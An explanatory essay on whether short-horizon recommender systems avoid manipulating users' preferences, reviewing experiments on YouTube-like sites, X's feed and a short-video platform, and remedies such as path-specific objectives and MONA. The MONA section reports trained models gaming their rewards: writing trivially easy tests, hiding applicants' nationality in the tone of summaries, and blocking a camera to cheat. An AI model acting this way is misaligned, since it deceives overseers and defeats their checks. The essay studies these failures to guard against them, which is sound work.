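The channel that matches present opinions starts at 0.5. The easily led viewer moves towards it much further than the stubborn one, so their average opinion falls and the channel follows it down. The channel changes the easily led viewer's mind even though that was never its objective. The planner goes further in the same direction because converting the easily led viewer is easier than persuading the stubborn one.

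As with the users on the circle, the myopic system causes a smaller version of the planner's shift. The shift in this example comes from serving one item to people who disagree. With a single viewer, neither channel would change her opinion in the long run, because each could settle on exactly her starting position.

Sprenger and colleagues report that the simpler recommender compares favourably with the one that plans ahead, and they show a case where their approaches change opinions drastically. Mariano and Frasca's later design, in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), uses an infinite horizon but adds something like the safe-shift penalty by penalising polarisation and large departures from the opinions users would have had with no recommender. They prove the system is stable if the weights on engagement and these penalties meet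 certain conditions. If the weight on engagement is too high, opinions can become unstable.

### More reward without any change in taste

A planner can also get more engagement than a myopic system when nobody's tastes change, so higher engagement at a longer horizon isn't by itself a sign of manipulation. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example in which a site has two equally common types of user and can't tell them apart at first. Each user stays until she sees an item she doesn't like.

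| Category | Chance that type 1 likes an item | Chance that type 2 likes an item |
|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 10% |
| Second | 79% | 81% |

A myopic site always recommends the second category, because a new user has an 80 per cent chance of liking it, compared with 52.5 per cent for the first. On average, users enjoy 4.01 items before they leave. The best long-term policy is always to recommend the first category, which raises the average to 9.55. Nearly all of that comes from type 1 users, who enjoy 19 items each. Type 2 users enjoy about 0.1 items, compared with more than four on the myopic site.

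## What do experiments with real users show?

To test directly whether a short horizon protects users' preferences, researchers would have to assign users at random to recommenders that differ only in their horizon. Suppose a news site splits its new readers into three groups: one gets a recommender with γ = 0, another gets the same recommender with γ = 0.99, and the third sees random stories. Each recommender trains only on data from its own group, because a myopic system trained on logs from the γ = 0.99 recommender might copy some of its choices. Every few months, the researchers ask all readers to choose from the same list of stories, on a page that neither recommender controls.

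Suppose that after a year, readers pick sensational stories on this page 40 per cent of the time in the random group, 50 per cent in the myopic group and 55 per cent in the long-horizon group. The myopic recommender has added 10 points, and the longer horizon has added another 5. An experiment without the random group would detect only the 5-point difference.

The closest experiments with people varied a displayed rating, the slant of a list of videos, a whole feed, or the ranking of a single clip, but not the recommender's horizon. Kuaishou's published A/B tests involve reinforcement learning, but they compare systems that differ in several ways and report only what people did in the app.

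The experiments also measure different outcomes. Consumption is what people watch and for how long. An attitude is a view about the world, such as whether a criminal investigation is fair. Taste is how much someone values the items themselves. An attitude can change while taste stays the same, as when a reader comes to dislike a politician but enjoys articles about him as much as before.

### Ratings that follow the prediction

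Many sites show a predicted rating next to each item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues, reports three laboratory experiments on how these predictions affect people's own ratings.

In one experiment, 206 people watched an episode of a little-known sitcom and rated it out of 5. The researchers told some of them that a recommender had predicted they would give it 1.5, and told others 4.5, but they had made up both numbers.

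| When people saw the prediction | Average rating if told 1.5 | Average rating if told 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After watching | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before watching, from a system "in its early stages" | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction gave the episode 3.22 on average. The 0.70-point gap in the top row is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large. When the team described the system as an early version, the gap shrank to 0.25 points and was no longer statistically significant.

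Showing people the predicted rating after the episode affected their own ratings about as much as showing it before. A number shown afterward can't have changed how they experienced the episode, so it probably changed how they turned that experience into a rating. Studies that treat ratings as a record of taste may therefore mistake this effect for a change in taste.

In a second experiment, 197 people each watched a show chosen by a working recommender. They saw either the system's real prediction of their rating, that prediction raised or lowered by 1.5 points, or no prediction. On average, people who saw the raised prediction rated the show 0.40 points above the real prediction, and those who saw the lowered one rated it 0.12 points below. A 3-point difference in the displayed prediction therefore moved ratings by about half a point. People who saw the real prediction gave almost the same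 ratings as those who saw none.

The third experiment varied the size of the change for each person, and ratings shifted roughly in proportion. ERIM's *Understanding the Effects of Recommender Systems on Consumer Views and Behaviors*, the abstract of a talk on such experiments, reports that displayed recommendations also affect how much people are willing to pay.

A one-step system rewarded for ratings could exploit this by adding 1.5 points to the displayed prediction, which would gain it about a quarter of a point. A short horizon would not prevent this, because the gain would arrive within the same step, as it does with a misleading headline.

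This effect alone probably wouldn't move a viewer's ratings far, though. Suppose a viewer would rate a certain kind of comedy 3 without seeing a prediction, and each rating moves a sixth of the way towards the displayed prediction. If the system displays 4.5, she gives 3.25. If it then displays 3.25 for the next comedy, she gives about 3.04. Learning from her ratings brings the system's predictions back to her own taste, because she has a new experience to judge with each comedy. In the meantime, the system looks more accurate than it is, because its first error was 1.5 points but appears to be 1.25.

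### Half an hour of slanted recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people on a site built to look like YouTube. They varied the site's recommendations, using real videos about gun control and the minimum wage.

In three of the experiments, people answered questions about their views and came back a week later to watch videos. The team randomly assigned each person a first video and one of two recommenders. After each video, the balanced recommender offered two videos from each side of the debate. The slanted one generally offered three from the same side as the video the person had just watched and one from the other side. People watched up to five videos over 15 to 30 minutes and then answered questions again. In the fourth experiment, the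 team assigned people a sequence of videos that was either constant or increasingly extreme.

The slanted recommender is a crude version of a greedy system, because it follows the viewer's last choice and doesn't plan. It changed which videos people chose and how long they stayed on the site, but it had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. The first video did affect the attitudes of moderates, so the surveys could detect some changes. These experiments are fairly direct evidence that a recommender can change consumption without changing attitudes much, at least within half an hour.

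However, the two recommenders may not have shown people very different videos. Suppose a viewer starts with a video in favour of gun control and picks at random from each list. About 2.5 of her next four videos will also favour it with the slanted recommender, compared with 2 with the balanced one. If she always picks videos on her own side, all four will favour it with either recommender. The experiments therefore test whether an at most modest difference in what people watch changes their minds.

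People's behaviour can also change over a longer period while their attitudes stay the same. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Haroon and colleagues with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Seven weeks on X's feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced some Facebook and Instagram users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. According to *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), these users spent less time on the platforms and saw substantially different political content, but the academics detected no change in their political attitudes or polarisation. The paper points out that switching an algorithm off might have no effect even if switching it on had a lasting one.

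In the summer of 2023, researchers ran an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, without the company's involvement. X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active US users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off.

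| Change in percentage points | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gave priority to issues Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

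All the changes from switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, and none of those from switching it off are. Switching it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

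The comparison for switching off had three times as many people, so a lack of data doesn't explain its null result. If switching off had fully reversed the effect, the index would have changed by about −0.12. The published estimate is 0.017, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal.

Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58 per cent fewer by news organisations. People who switched to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts they would still see if they switched back. To check this, the team examined what each person's chronological feed would contain at the end of the experiment. Among people who had originally used that feed, those assigned to the algorithm would see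 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts than those who had stayed.

The follow list can therefore preserve the algorithm's influence even if the user's taste hasn't changed. Someone may follow an activist in July, lose interest by August, and keep seeing his posts because she never unfollows him. A chronological feed is also a poor baseline for anyone who has used the algorithm, because the algorithm helped to choose the accounts in it. An experiment that switches such users to a chronological feed may underestimate the induced shift.

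Taking people off the platform avoids that problem. Gauthier and colleagues note that deactivating Facebook did reduce political polarisation in a 2018 experiment. But deactivation removes friends' posts and everything else on the site along with the recommender.

The asymmetry could also arise because people had chosen their original feed themselves, and those who opt for a chronological feed may react differently to what they see. The asymmetry remained when the team reweighted the two groups to match on characteristics such as age and education, but the groups could still differ in other traits, such as a desire for control.

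The experiment doesn't show that X gained from changing anyone's views. If X ranked posts mainly by their predicted engagement, as *Ranking by engagement* describes, a largely myopic ranking model shifted attitudes in seven weeks. The posts in the algorithmic feed had almost five times as many likes on average, which fits that description. But Gauthier and colleagues don't report X's horizon, and they note that results like theirs depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. They also measured mostly attitudes rather than tastes. The decision to follow an account is closer to taste, but people also follow accounts they dislike to keep an eye on them.

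### Deeper attitudes and passing feelings

Switching on X's algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported or on affective polarisation. Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which could take more than a few weeks to change.

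Gauthier and colleagues report that a more targeted change did influence affective polarisation. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, researchers used a browser extension to move posts expressing partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down within X's algorithmic feed. The two results are compatible, because this experiment moved hostile posts, while the other compared two whole feeds that differed in many ways.

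A single post can also change how readers feel. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares tweets chosen by an engagement-based algorithm with the most recent ones. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more hostility towards the other side and made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about their political opponents. That is larger than the effect on opinions after seven weeks on X, but it is an effect on readers' immediate reactions. If such reactions lasted and added up, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed should probably have increased affective polarisation, but it didn't detectably do so.

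### A reminder to sleep

In the X experiment, the effect persisted through users' follow lists. Effects can also persist through a recommender's own training data. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms, in which 28 celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

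The campaign ran for about a week in spring 2022. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the platform slightly raised the clips' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one clip. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18 per cent of the first group received a clip, and 2 per cent of the second did.

The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. While it ran, the first group spent 14.75 per cent more time on the app in those late hours and 2.18 per cent more overall. Their total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six more weeks before the difference disappeared. Their late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week.

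Among people who saw a clip only because of the campaign, late-night use rose by an estimated 93 per cent. This percentage probably exaggerates how much their habits changed, because it divides their extra time by the average for the whole sample, a third of whom never opened the app in those hours during the campaign. The people who could receive a boosted clip already used the app at night, so their own late-night use was probably much higher than that average to begin with.

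Luo and colleagues think the campaign corrected an error in the recommender. On their account, the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content, so it rarely showed them any and never collected the data that would have revealed the mistake. The campaign made it show them this content. When users responded, it updated its estimates and kept recommending related videos after the campaign ended. This explanation doesn't require anyone's taste to have changed. It involves the same data loop as Chaney and colleagues' simulation, except that here a small outside push makes the recommendations fit better.

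The feeds did show a lasting change. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9 per cent higher than in the control group (about 4.1 per cent of the feed, compared with 3.9), and the shares for anime and sport were also higher. These categories tended to be popular with people who liked celebrity videos. But the share of celebrity entertainment was only 0.6 per cent higher, which is less than one might expect if the recommender had mainly discovered a hidden interest in celebrities. Another possible explanation is that people who stay up later want different videos at that hour.

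To separate the recommender's part from the users', Luo and colleagues split what people play into two factors:

videos played = videos recommended × conversion rate

The conversion rate is the share of recommended videos that users play for at least five seconds. An average user of this platform receives about 400 recommendations a day and plays 120 of them, a rate of 30 per cent. If that number rises to 132, the platform may be recommending 440 videos while her conversion rate stays at 30 per cent, or it may still be recommending 400 while her conversion rate has risen to 33 per cent.

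In the experiment, the mix of recommendations shifted, and conversion rates rose in almost every category. The rise in conversion rates is hard to interpret, because the recommender might have become better at choosing videos within each category, or users might have become more willing to watch whatever came next. We can't distinguish these explanations from logs alone. Random assignment establishes that the campaign increased use of the app, but not whether users already had a taste for what the recommender showed them or a celebrity had started them on a new late-night habit.

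### Users who steer the algorithm

People who know that a site learns from their behaviour may also change their clicks on purpose. The reader described earlier, for example, skips gossip she would enjoy so that it stays out of her feed. Suppose she would normally click on 60 per cent of gossip items but now skips two-thirds of the ones she would have clicked. Her click rate falls to 20 per cent, and an analyst who sees only the log would wrongly conclude that she has lost most of her interest in gossip.

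It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and conclude that a recommender created an interest the user already had. For example, a user who wants more cooking videos might play several to the end without watching them. The recommender then shows the user more, and the log looks as if the recommendations created the interest in cooking.

An experiment could detect this behaviour by changing what people believe about the algorithm while keeping the recommendations the same. The site could tell half its readers that it learns from clicks and the other half that it learns only from an initial questionnaire, then show both groups the same stories. Any difference in their clicks couldn't be due to the stories changing their tastes.

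Users still have a reason to steer their recommendations when the recommender is myopic. It ignores later rewards when it chooses an item, but it still uses past clicks to estimate what a user likes, so her clicks today affect her feed tomorrow, and she can choose them with that in mind. The ideal experiment therefore measures tastes on a page where choices don't affect future recommendations, and tells users so.

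### What a null result can exclude

A null result is good evidence against effects large enough for the experiment to detect. If opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 30 points, a single experiment that split all 8,883 people in the YouTube experiments into two equal groups would usually have detected a difference of about 2 points. The actual experiments divided people between issues and starting videos, which made them less precise, although comparing people's answers with their own earlier ones helps. *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, acknowledges practical limits to the effects such experiments can detect.

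These numbers allow a rough test of the two-topic model, in which each item moves a user's taste a fraction h of the way towards it. The test treats political opinion as the taste and assumes that viewers pick at random from the lists. With h = 0.1, the slanted recommender should move people about 4 points further than the balanced one over four choices, which the experiments would probably have detected. With h = 0.01, the difference is only about half a point, which they would almost certainly have missed. Yet even at that rate, a greedy system can turn a slight preference into a strong one over about 200 recommendations. The YouTube results are therefore evidence against rapid conversion, but not against slow drift.

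An average of zero can also hide the opposite shifts that a greedy recommender can cause in similar users. Researchers can look for these by comparing how spread out the two groups' answers are, or by following individuals. A null result for the whole sample is also consistent with a large effect on a few people. If 1 per cent of viewers moved by 50 points and nobody else moved, the average would change by only half a point. Liu and colleagues say that their experiments can't rule out long-term effects or effects on small, vulnerable groups.

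### Do small effects add up?

Philine Widmer, a researcher on the X experiment, told the psychology news site PsyPost that the effects on political opinions were small by the usual conventions. But she pointed out that they emerged after just seven weeks, and that people have been using algorithmic feeds for years.

The effect's eventual size would depend on how much of it fades. The table shows four ways the shift of 0.12 standard deviations observed after seven weeks could continue.

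| What happens after the first seven weeks | Total shift after 49 weeks | Total shift in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Every seven weeks add 0.12, and nothing fades | 0.84 | Keeps growing |
| Every seven weeks add 0.12, and a quarter of the earlier shift fades | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Every seven weeks add 0.12, and half of the earlier shift fades | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Further exposure adds nothing, and nothing fades | 0.12 | 0.12 |

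People who switched the algorithm on answered the survey only once afterward, so their answers are consistent with every row. The results for switching it off provide some evidence for telling the rows apart. In the first three rows, long-time users who switch off should end up 0.12 behind those who stay on, because they miss seven weeks of additions while the fading continues as before. The last row is the only one that predicts no gap. The confidence interval excludes a gap as large as 0.12.

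So the results for long-time users don't fit steady accumulation, unless the accounts they followed kept influencing them in the same way after the switch. Gauthier and colleagues think this happened. If so, the effect could still be growing in both groups, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it. The two groups of users may also simply respond differently.

Luo and colleagues tracked their users for eight weeks after the campaign, which shows more clearly how the effect faded. The effect on late-night use fell from 13.8 per cent during the campaign to no more than 6.9 per cent afterwards, then declined much more slowly, so it didn't fade at a single rate. Part of it seems to have depended on the campaign itself, while the rest lasted for at least two months. A one-week test would have missed both the sharp drop and the slow decline that followed.

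This effect came from at most one boosted clip per person. An ordinary recommender makes hundreds of choices a day, so even small influences that each fade within weeks could add up to a steady, noticeable effect as long as the exposure continues. The influence could also disappear if people get bored or if their friends and other reading counteract it.

Running an experiment for longer isn't enough, because participants drop out and the platform may change its algorithm without telling anyone. If researchers also surveyed people more often, such as at one, three, seven and fifteen weeks, they could see whether a shift was growing or levelling off. They could then give everyone the same feed, with the same list of followed accounts, and survey them again. Any remaining difference would be in the users rather than their feeds.

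## What can replace or supplement a short horizon?

A short horizon leaves room for side effects and one-step influence. It also removes any reward for keeping a user's trust or for saving a favourite song until it is fresh again. The alternatives are more selective. Most change which version of the user's preferences determines the system's reward, and a few limit how much preferences shift, whatever the cause.

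### Rewarding predicted clicks

In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to stop a recommender system from earning reward by changing the user's opinions. They saw little that designers could do about the effect of content on opinions, so they proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's *original* opinions, rather than for the user's actual clicks.

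With γ = 0.9 and a reward for actual engagement, showing the news reader sensational stories earned a total of 8.3, and showing her dry ones earned 8.0. If the reward is instead based on her original preferences, (0.8, 0.2), a sensational story scores 0.2 however many she has read, so the totals become 2.0 for sensational stories and 8.0 for dry ones. The system then shows her dry stories at any horizon.

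This works only if the predictions leave out the effect of earlier posts. Suppose engineers train the model on ordinary logs, and it learns that people with her original opinions click on most of the sensational stories they see after reading one. The system can then raise its predicted clicks by showing her a first sensational story, which restores the incentive. Carey and colleagues suggest using a model that treats posts as independent, or training one on data from people who each saw only one post. Either model would probably also miss boredom, because it couldn't learn how people react to a second story on the same subject.

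They also warn that removing an incentive to control one variable does little good if another variable is a proxy for it. For example, a site might score a reader's clicks by her original opinions but also reward the recommender whenever she follows a new account. The recommendations that get her to follow political activists could be much the same as those that would change her politics.

### Path-specific objectives

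The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues remove the reward for changing preferences but let the system plan for other things. Training follows four steps:

1. Designers mark part of the world as *delicate*, which means that it is open to deliberate manipulation and hard to write a good reward for. Preferences can qualify because there may be no agreed ranking of them, or because it may be wrong for a system to enforce one.
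2. They choose a default course for the delicate part. They can simulate how the user's preferences would develop under a policy they trust, assume a simple rule for how preferences usually develop, or hold them at their current values.
3. They score each possible recommendation by the reward it would earn if her preferences followed the default course and everything else responded as usual.
4. They train the system to maximise this score. The default course must not depend on the recommendation, even indirectly, or the incentive returns.

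The table applies three scoring rules to the news reader, with γ = 0.9. In the last two columns, a friend has already changed her preferences to (0.3, 0.9). The path-specific rule holds her preferences at their current values.

| Preferences used for scoring | Original tastes: dry stories | Original tastes: sensational stories | After the friend: dry stories | After the friend: sensational stories |
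|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her actual preferences at each step | 8.0 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Her original preferences | 8.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Path-specific | 8.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 9.0 |

Only the path-specific system both leaves her alone at first and adapts when she changes for other reasons. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent hurrying to an ice-cream cone before it melts. The agent won't push a person off the path and into the river to clear a short cut, but it will take the short cut if the person is already in the river, even if it knocked them in by accident. Similarly, a recommender that shifted a reader's tastes as a side effect would then serve the new tastes.

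They tested the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, where population-based training had made drift worse. They marked readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, because they thought a site may fairly earn loyalty through good service. They changed only the score that population-based training used to compare recommenders, calculating it as if readers' interests had followed the default course.

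All three kinds of default reduced the drift in interests by the end of training, and the simulated random policy did slightly better than the others. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15 per cent longer. Loyalty drifted about as much as before, as intended.

Interests still drifted. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and an accurate recommender causes more because it shows people the same topics more often. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if side effects on the delicate part are unlikely to be bad. They give a counterexample in which the content that most interests someone also happens to radicalise them.

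The method is also hard to use outside a simulation. To score a slate, designers need to know how a reader would respond to it if it had not affected her tastes. An experiment can show different slates to different groups, but the same reader can't both see a slate and go without it. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions. Designers would also need a way to observe preferences and a causal map of what affects them.

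### Which version of the user should decide?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare eight objectives for systems whose users can change. Earlier examples covered three of them: real-time, final and myopic reward. Of the other five, four are most relevant here.

*Initial reward* scores every step by the user's initial preferences, much as Carey and colleagues proposed. Its main weakness is *lock-in*. Suppose developers train a therapy chatbot to maximise the approval of a user named Charlie, using a model of his preferences at the start, when he endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later wouldn't necessarily help, because the chatbot may already have kept him from changing his mind.

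Optimizing for initial reward can also move someone away from his initial preferences. For example, an assistant that scored everything by Derek's original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even if he became miserable.

*Natural-shift reward* scores each step by the preferences the user would have had by then if the system had done nothing. Path-specific objectives with a simulated default work similarly. This avoids holding people to their initial preferences, but it doesn't reward the system for helping them develop better than they would have without it. It doesn't protect Derek either, because he would have kept his ambition without the assistant.

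*Constrained real-time reward* uses the person's preferences at each moment, but allows only policies under which those preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system.

*Unambiguous desirability* requires that every possible version of the user rate the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. If several policies pass, the system must not choose one if another passing policy is rated higher by some version and lower by none.

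Bob, who returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone, shows how these rules differ. In that state he rates inaction at 10 and a conspiracy theory at −100, and as a believer he rates them at −100 and 100. Over ten steps, the best policies are:

| Objective | Bob starts in his natural state | Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Conspiracy theories throughout | Conspiracy theories throughout |
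| Myopic reward | Leave him alone | Conspiracy theories throughout |
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Conspiracy theories throughout |
| Natural-shift reward | Leave him alone | One conspiracy theory, then leave him alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Unambiguous desirability | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

Under the last two objectives, the system never acts. With unambiguous desirability, this is because natural Bob can veto any plan. He rates ten steps of inaction at 100 in total, but replacing even one step with a conspiracy theory lowers his total to −10, so he rejects every plan that includes one. His veto applies even when Bob arrives as a believer, who rates ten steps of inaction at −1,000.

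Constrained real-time reward also leads to inaction, but for a different reason. Recommending a conspiracy theory before the last step would make Bob a believer when he would otherwise have been in his natural state, so the constraint forbids it. Recommending one at the last step would change him too late to break the constraint, but he would rate it 110 points lower than being left alone.

Diana's personal trainer would be stuck in the same way, because when Diana is tired she would veto nudges that she would be glad of when she has more energy.

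Unambiguous desirability does allow action when the different versions of a person agree. Suppose the system could also show Bob a science documentary, which he rates at 20 in his natural state and −50 as a believer. Both versions of Bob prefer the documentary to nothing, so a plan of showing him only documentaries meets the criterion.

But the rule compares totals over the whole plan. Over 12 steps, natural Bob gives a plan of 11 documentaries and one conspiracy theory a total of 120, the same as he gives inaction. That plan passes too, and the believer prefers it to 12 documentaries. Enough welcome recommendations can therefore offset an unwelcome one. Applying the rule to each step separately would prevent this, but would restrict the system even more.

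For a recommender, inaction presumably means recommending nothing. Carroll, Foote and colleagues suggest that if no other policy is unambiguously good, developers should consider whether to build the system at all.

### A short horizon with a far-sighted overseer

Another option is to keep the one-step horizon but have an overseer look ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*. At each step, the system maximises

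immediate reward + approval

and gets no credit for later steps. Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer can be a person, a set of hand-written rules or another model, but the estimate must not depend on observing what the action leads to.

The trusting reader clicks on 80 per cent of clickbait and 60 per cent of ordinary news. If an editor expects clickbait to make her lose trust in the site and gives it an approval of −0.3, its score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Ordinary news, with an approval of zero, scores 0.6, so the site shows her the news.

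Adding a forecast of later engagement to the reward also keeps the horizon at one step, but the forecast will be higher for a story that changes readers' preferences if that change leads to more clicks. An editor can lower such a story's score regardless of how many clicks it would bring.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but very simple tests that were easy to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better.

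In the second setting, a language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then made decisions based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one. With MONA, it did about as well as possible without using nationality.

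The third was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. With a long horizon, the agent learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score with both. The fully myopic agent with good approval did the task as intended.

The method fails if approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model in training once again learned to hide nationality in the summary's tone, because the fixed copy responded to that signal. A site that replaced its editor's judgement with a forecast learned from later engagement could have a similar problem.

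None of these experiments involves a recommender. The closest link is a proposal by Everitt and colleagues to reward a content recommender using a frozen model of the user's preferences. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe this proposal as a special case of MONA with the ordinary reward removed.

A recommender would also need far more judgements than editors could make, so a platform would probably train a model to imitate them. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried learned approval in the grid setting and compared it with results from the original release:

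| Training method | Cheats by blocking the camera | Does the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely completes a task has little chance to cheat at it. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath attributes the poor result to too little training.

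MONA removes the incentive for slow strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee, but not for tricks that work in one step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer. They also accept that the system will miss good strategies that people don't understand, and they don't recommend MONA for the systems of 2025.

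For recommenders, slow drift in users' preferences may be the bigger problem. An editor who judges football reports one at a time could approve a thousand good ones in a row, and the reader could lose interest in everything else. To prevent this, the editor would have to consider what the reader has already seen.

### Limiting the shift

The remedies so far mostly change what the system gains from a shift. A limit on the shift itself also covers side effects. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose comparing a user's expected preferences under the recommender with those under a baseline policy. Write Δ(t) for the distance between the two at step t. A policy is acceptable only if

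Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B

and Δ(t) stays below a fixed cap at every step. B is a budget for influence over the whole period. Their paper is a formal sketch without experiments, and it leaves the cap, the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance open.

Suppose the two-topic user starts at 0.55 with h = 0.1, the baseline is random recommendations, and the cap is 0.1. The greedy system can show A twice, which opens a gap of 0.095, but a third showing would widen it to 0.136. In the long run, the site would have to keep her expected taste at about 0.6 or below by showing A no more than about 60 per cent of the time. A myopic recommender could obey this rule if it had a good forecast of her tastes. It would still be myopic, because the forecast would restrict its choices without rewarding it for later clicks.

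Kanwal and Tran's formulas don't quite match their aims. They present the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so a system could open nearly the whole permitted gap in one step. A speed limit would restrict how much the gap can grow between steps. The budget penalises a gap for lasting, even if the user is glad of the change. A constant gap of 0.05 uses up a budget of 1 after 20 steps.

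Using expected preferences also hides shifts in opposite directions. Showing A with probability p sends the two-topic user to one extreme or the other but leaves her expected taste unchanged. If the baseline is that her taste never changes, the measured gap stays at zero. Measuring the distance from the baseline in each of her possible futures, then averaging those distances, would reveal the shift.

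Deliberate randomness is a cruder limit. It reduces clicks and can itself shift people's tastes. Giving a small group of users random recommendations could still be valuable, because their data would help estimate the baseline that several of these remedies need.

### Asking users later

A reward based on later judgement discourages clickbait but encourages the system to convert Bob. Kanwal and Tran instead use later judgement as a limit. They would accept a policy only if the user's dissatisfaction, judged by her final preferences, stays below a threshold. The system then gains nothing by reducing dissatisfaction further, but it could still meet the threshold by changing what she approves of.

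Converted Bob would therefore pass this test. Kanwal and Tran combine it with other limits, including a rule that the system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. That rule would probably stop the conspiracy theories, but it wouldn't stop a site from giving someone a taste for gossip, because that taste needn't depend on a false belief.

A simple alternative is to ask the user both before and after, and count the lower score. Clickbait scored 0.8 beforehand and 0.1 afterwards, so it counts as 0.1 and ranks below ordinary news at 0.6. Converting Bob counts as −100 and ranks below leaving him alone at 10. But nudging Diana also counts as −100, so this rule has the same drawback as unambiguous desirability.

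The delay also matters, because a site that trains on answers users give a month later rewards whatever produced those answers, including any changes in the users during that month. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues raise a similar concern about a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce flattery by showing overseers the simulated results of an AI's actions. This hindsight may help with flattery, which takes one step, but they warn that it can bring back strategies that take several steps.

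### Who chooses the baseline?

A company that chooses its own baseline can make its influence look small. In the election-year example, it would have an obvious reason to choose the feed full of lurid headlines as the baseline rather than no recommender at all. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out that commercial pressures will often conflict with users' well-being.

Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting. For some systems it might be minimal intervention, while for educational software it might be a human tutor. They also distinguish a system's actions from the way designers present them. A video site might compare its recommender with random videos but leave autoplay on in both cases. The comparison would then leave out any effect of autoplay itself.

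Doing nothing is a poor baseline for someone whose preferences are already developing badly. Suppose a user is on course to become a heavy gambler. If a recommender encourages her gambling but the habit grows only as fast as it would have anyway, the recommender causes no shift from the baseline and uses none of its influence budget. Getting her interested in something else would use a lot of that budget. Kanwal and Tran accept that protecting someone's agency may require intervention in cases such as addiction.

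Carroll, Foote and colleagues likewise don't want to rule out all influence, since it may be the main purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot. They suggest that letting people express preferences about changes to their own preferences might help. Bob and Diana have identical payoffs, but Diana might say in advance that she wants someone to push her to exercise, while Bob might say that he never wants to become a conspiracy theorist. A system could then treat them differently.

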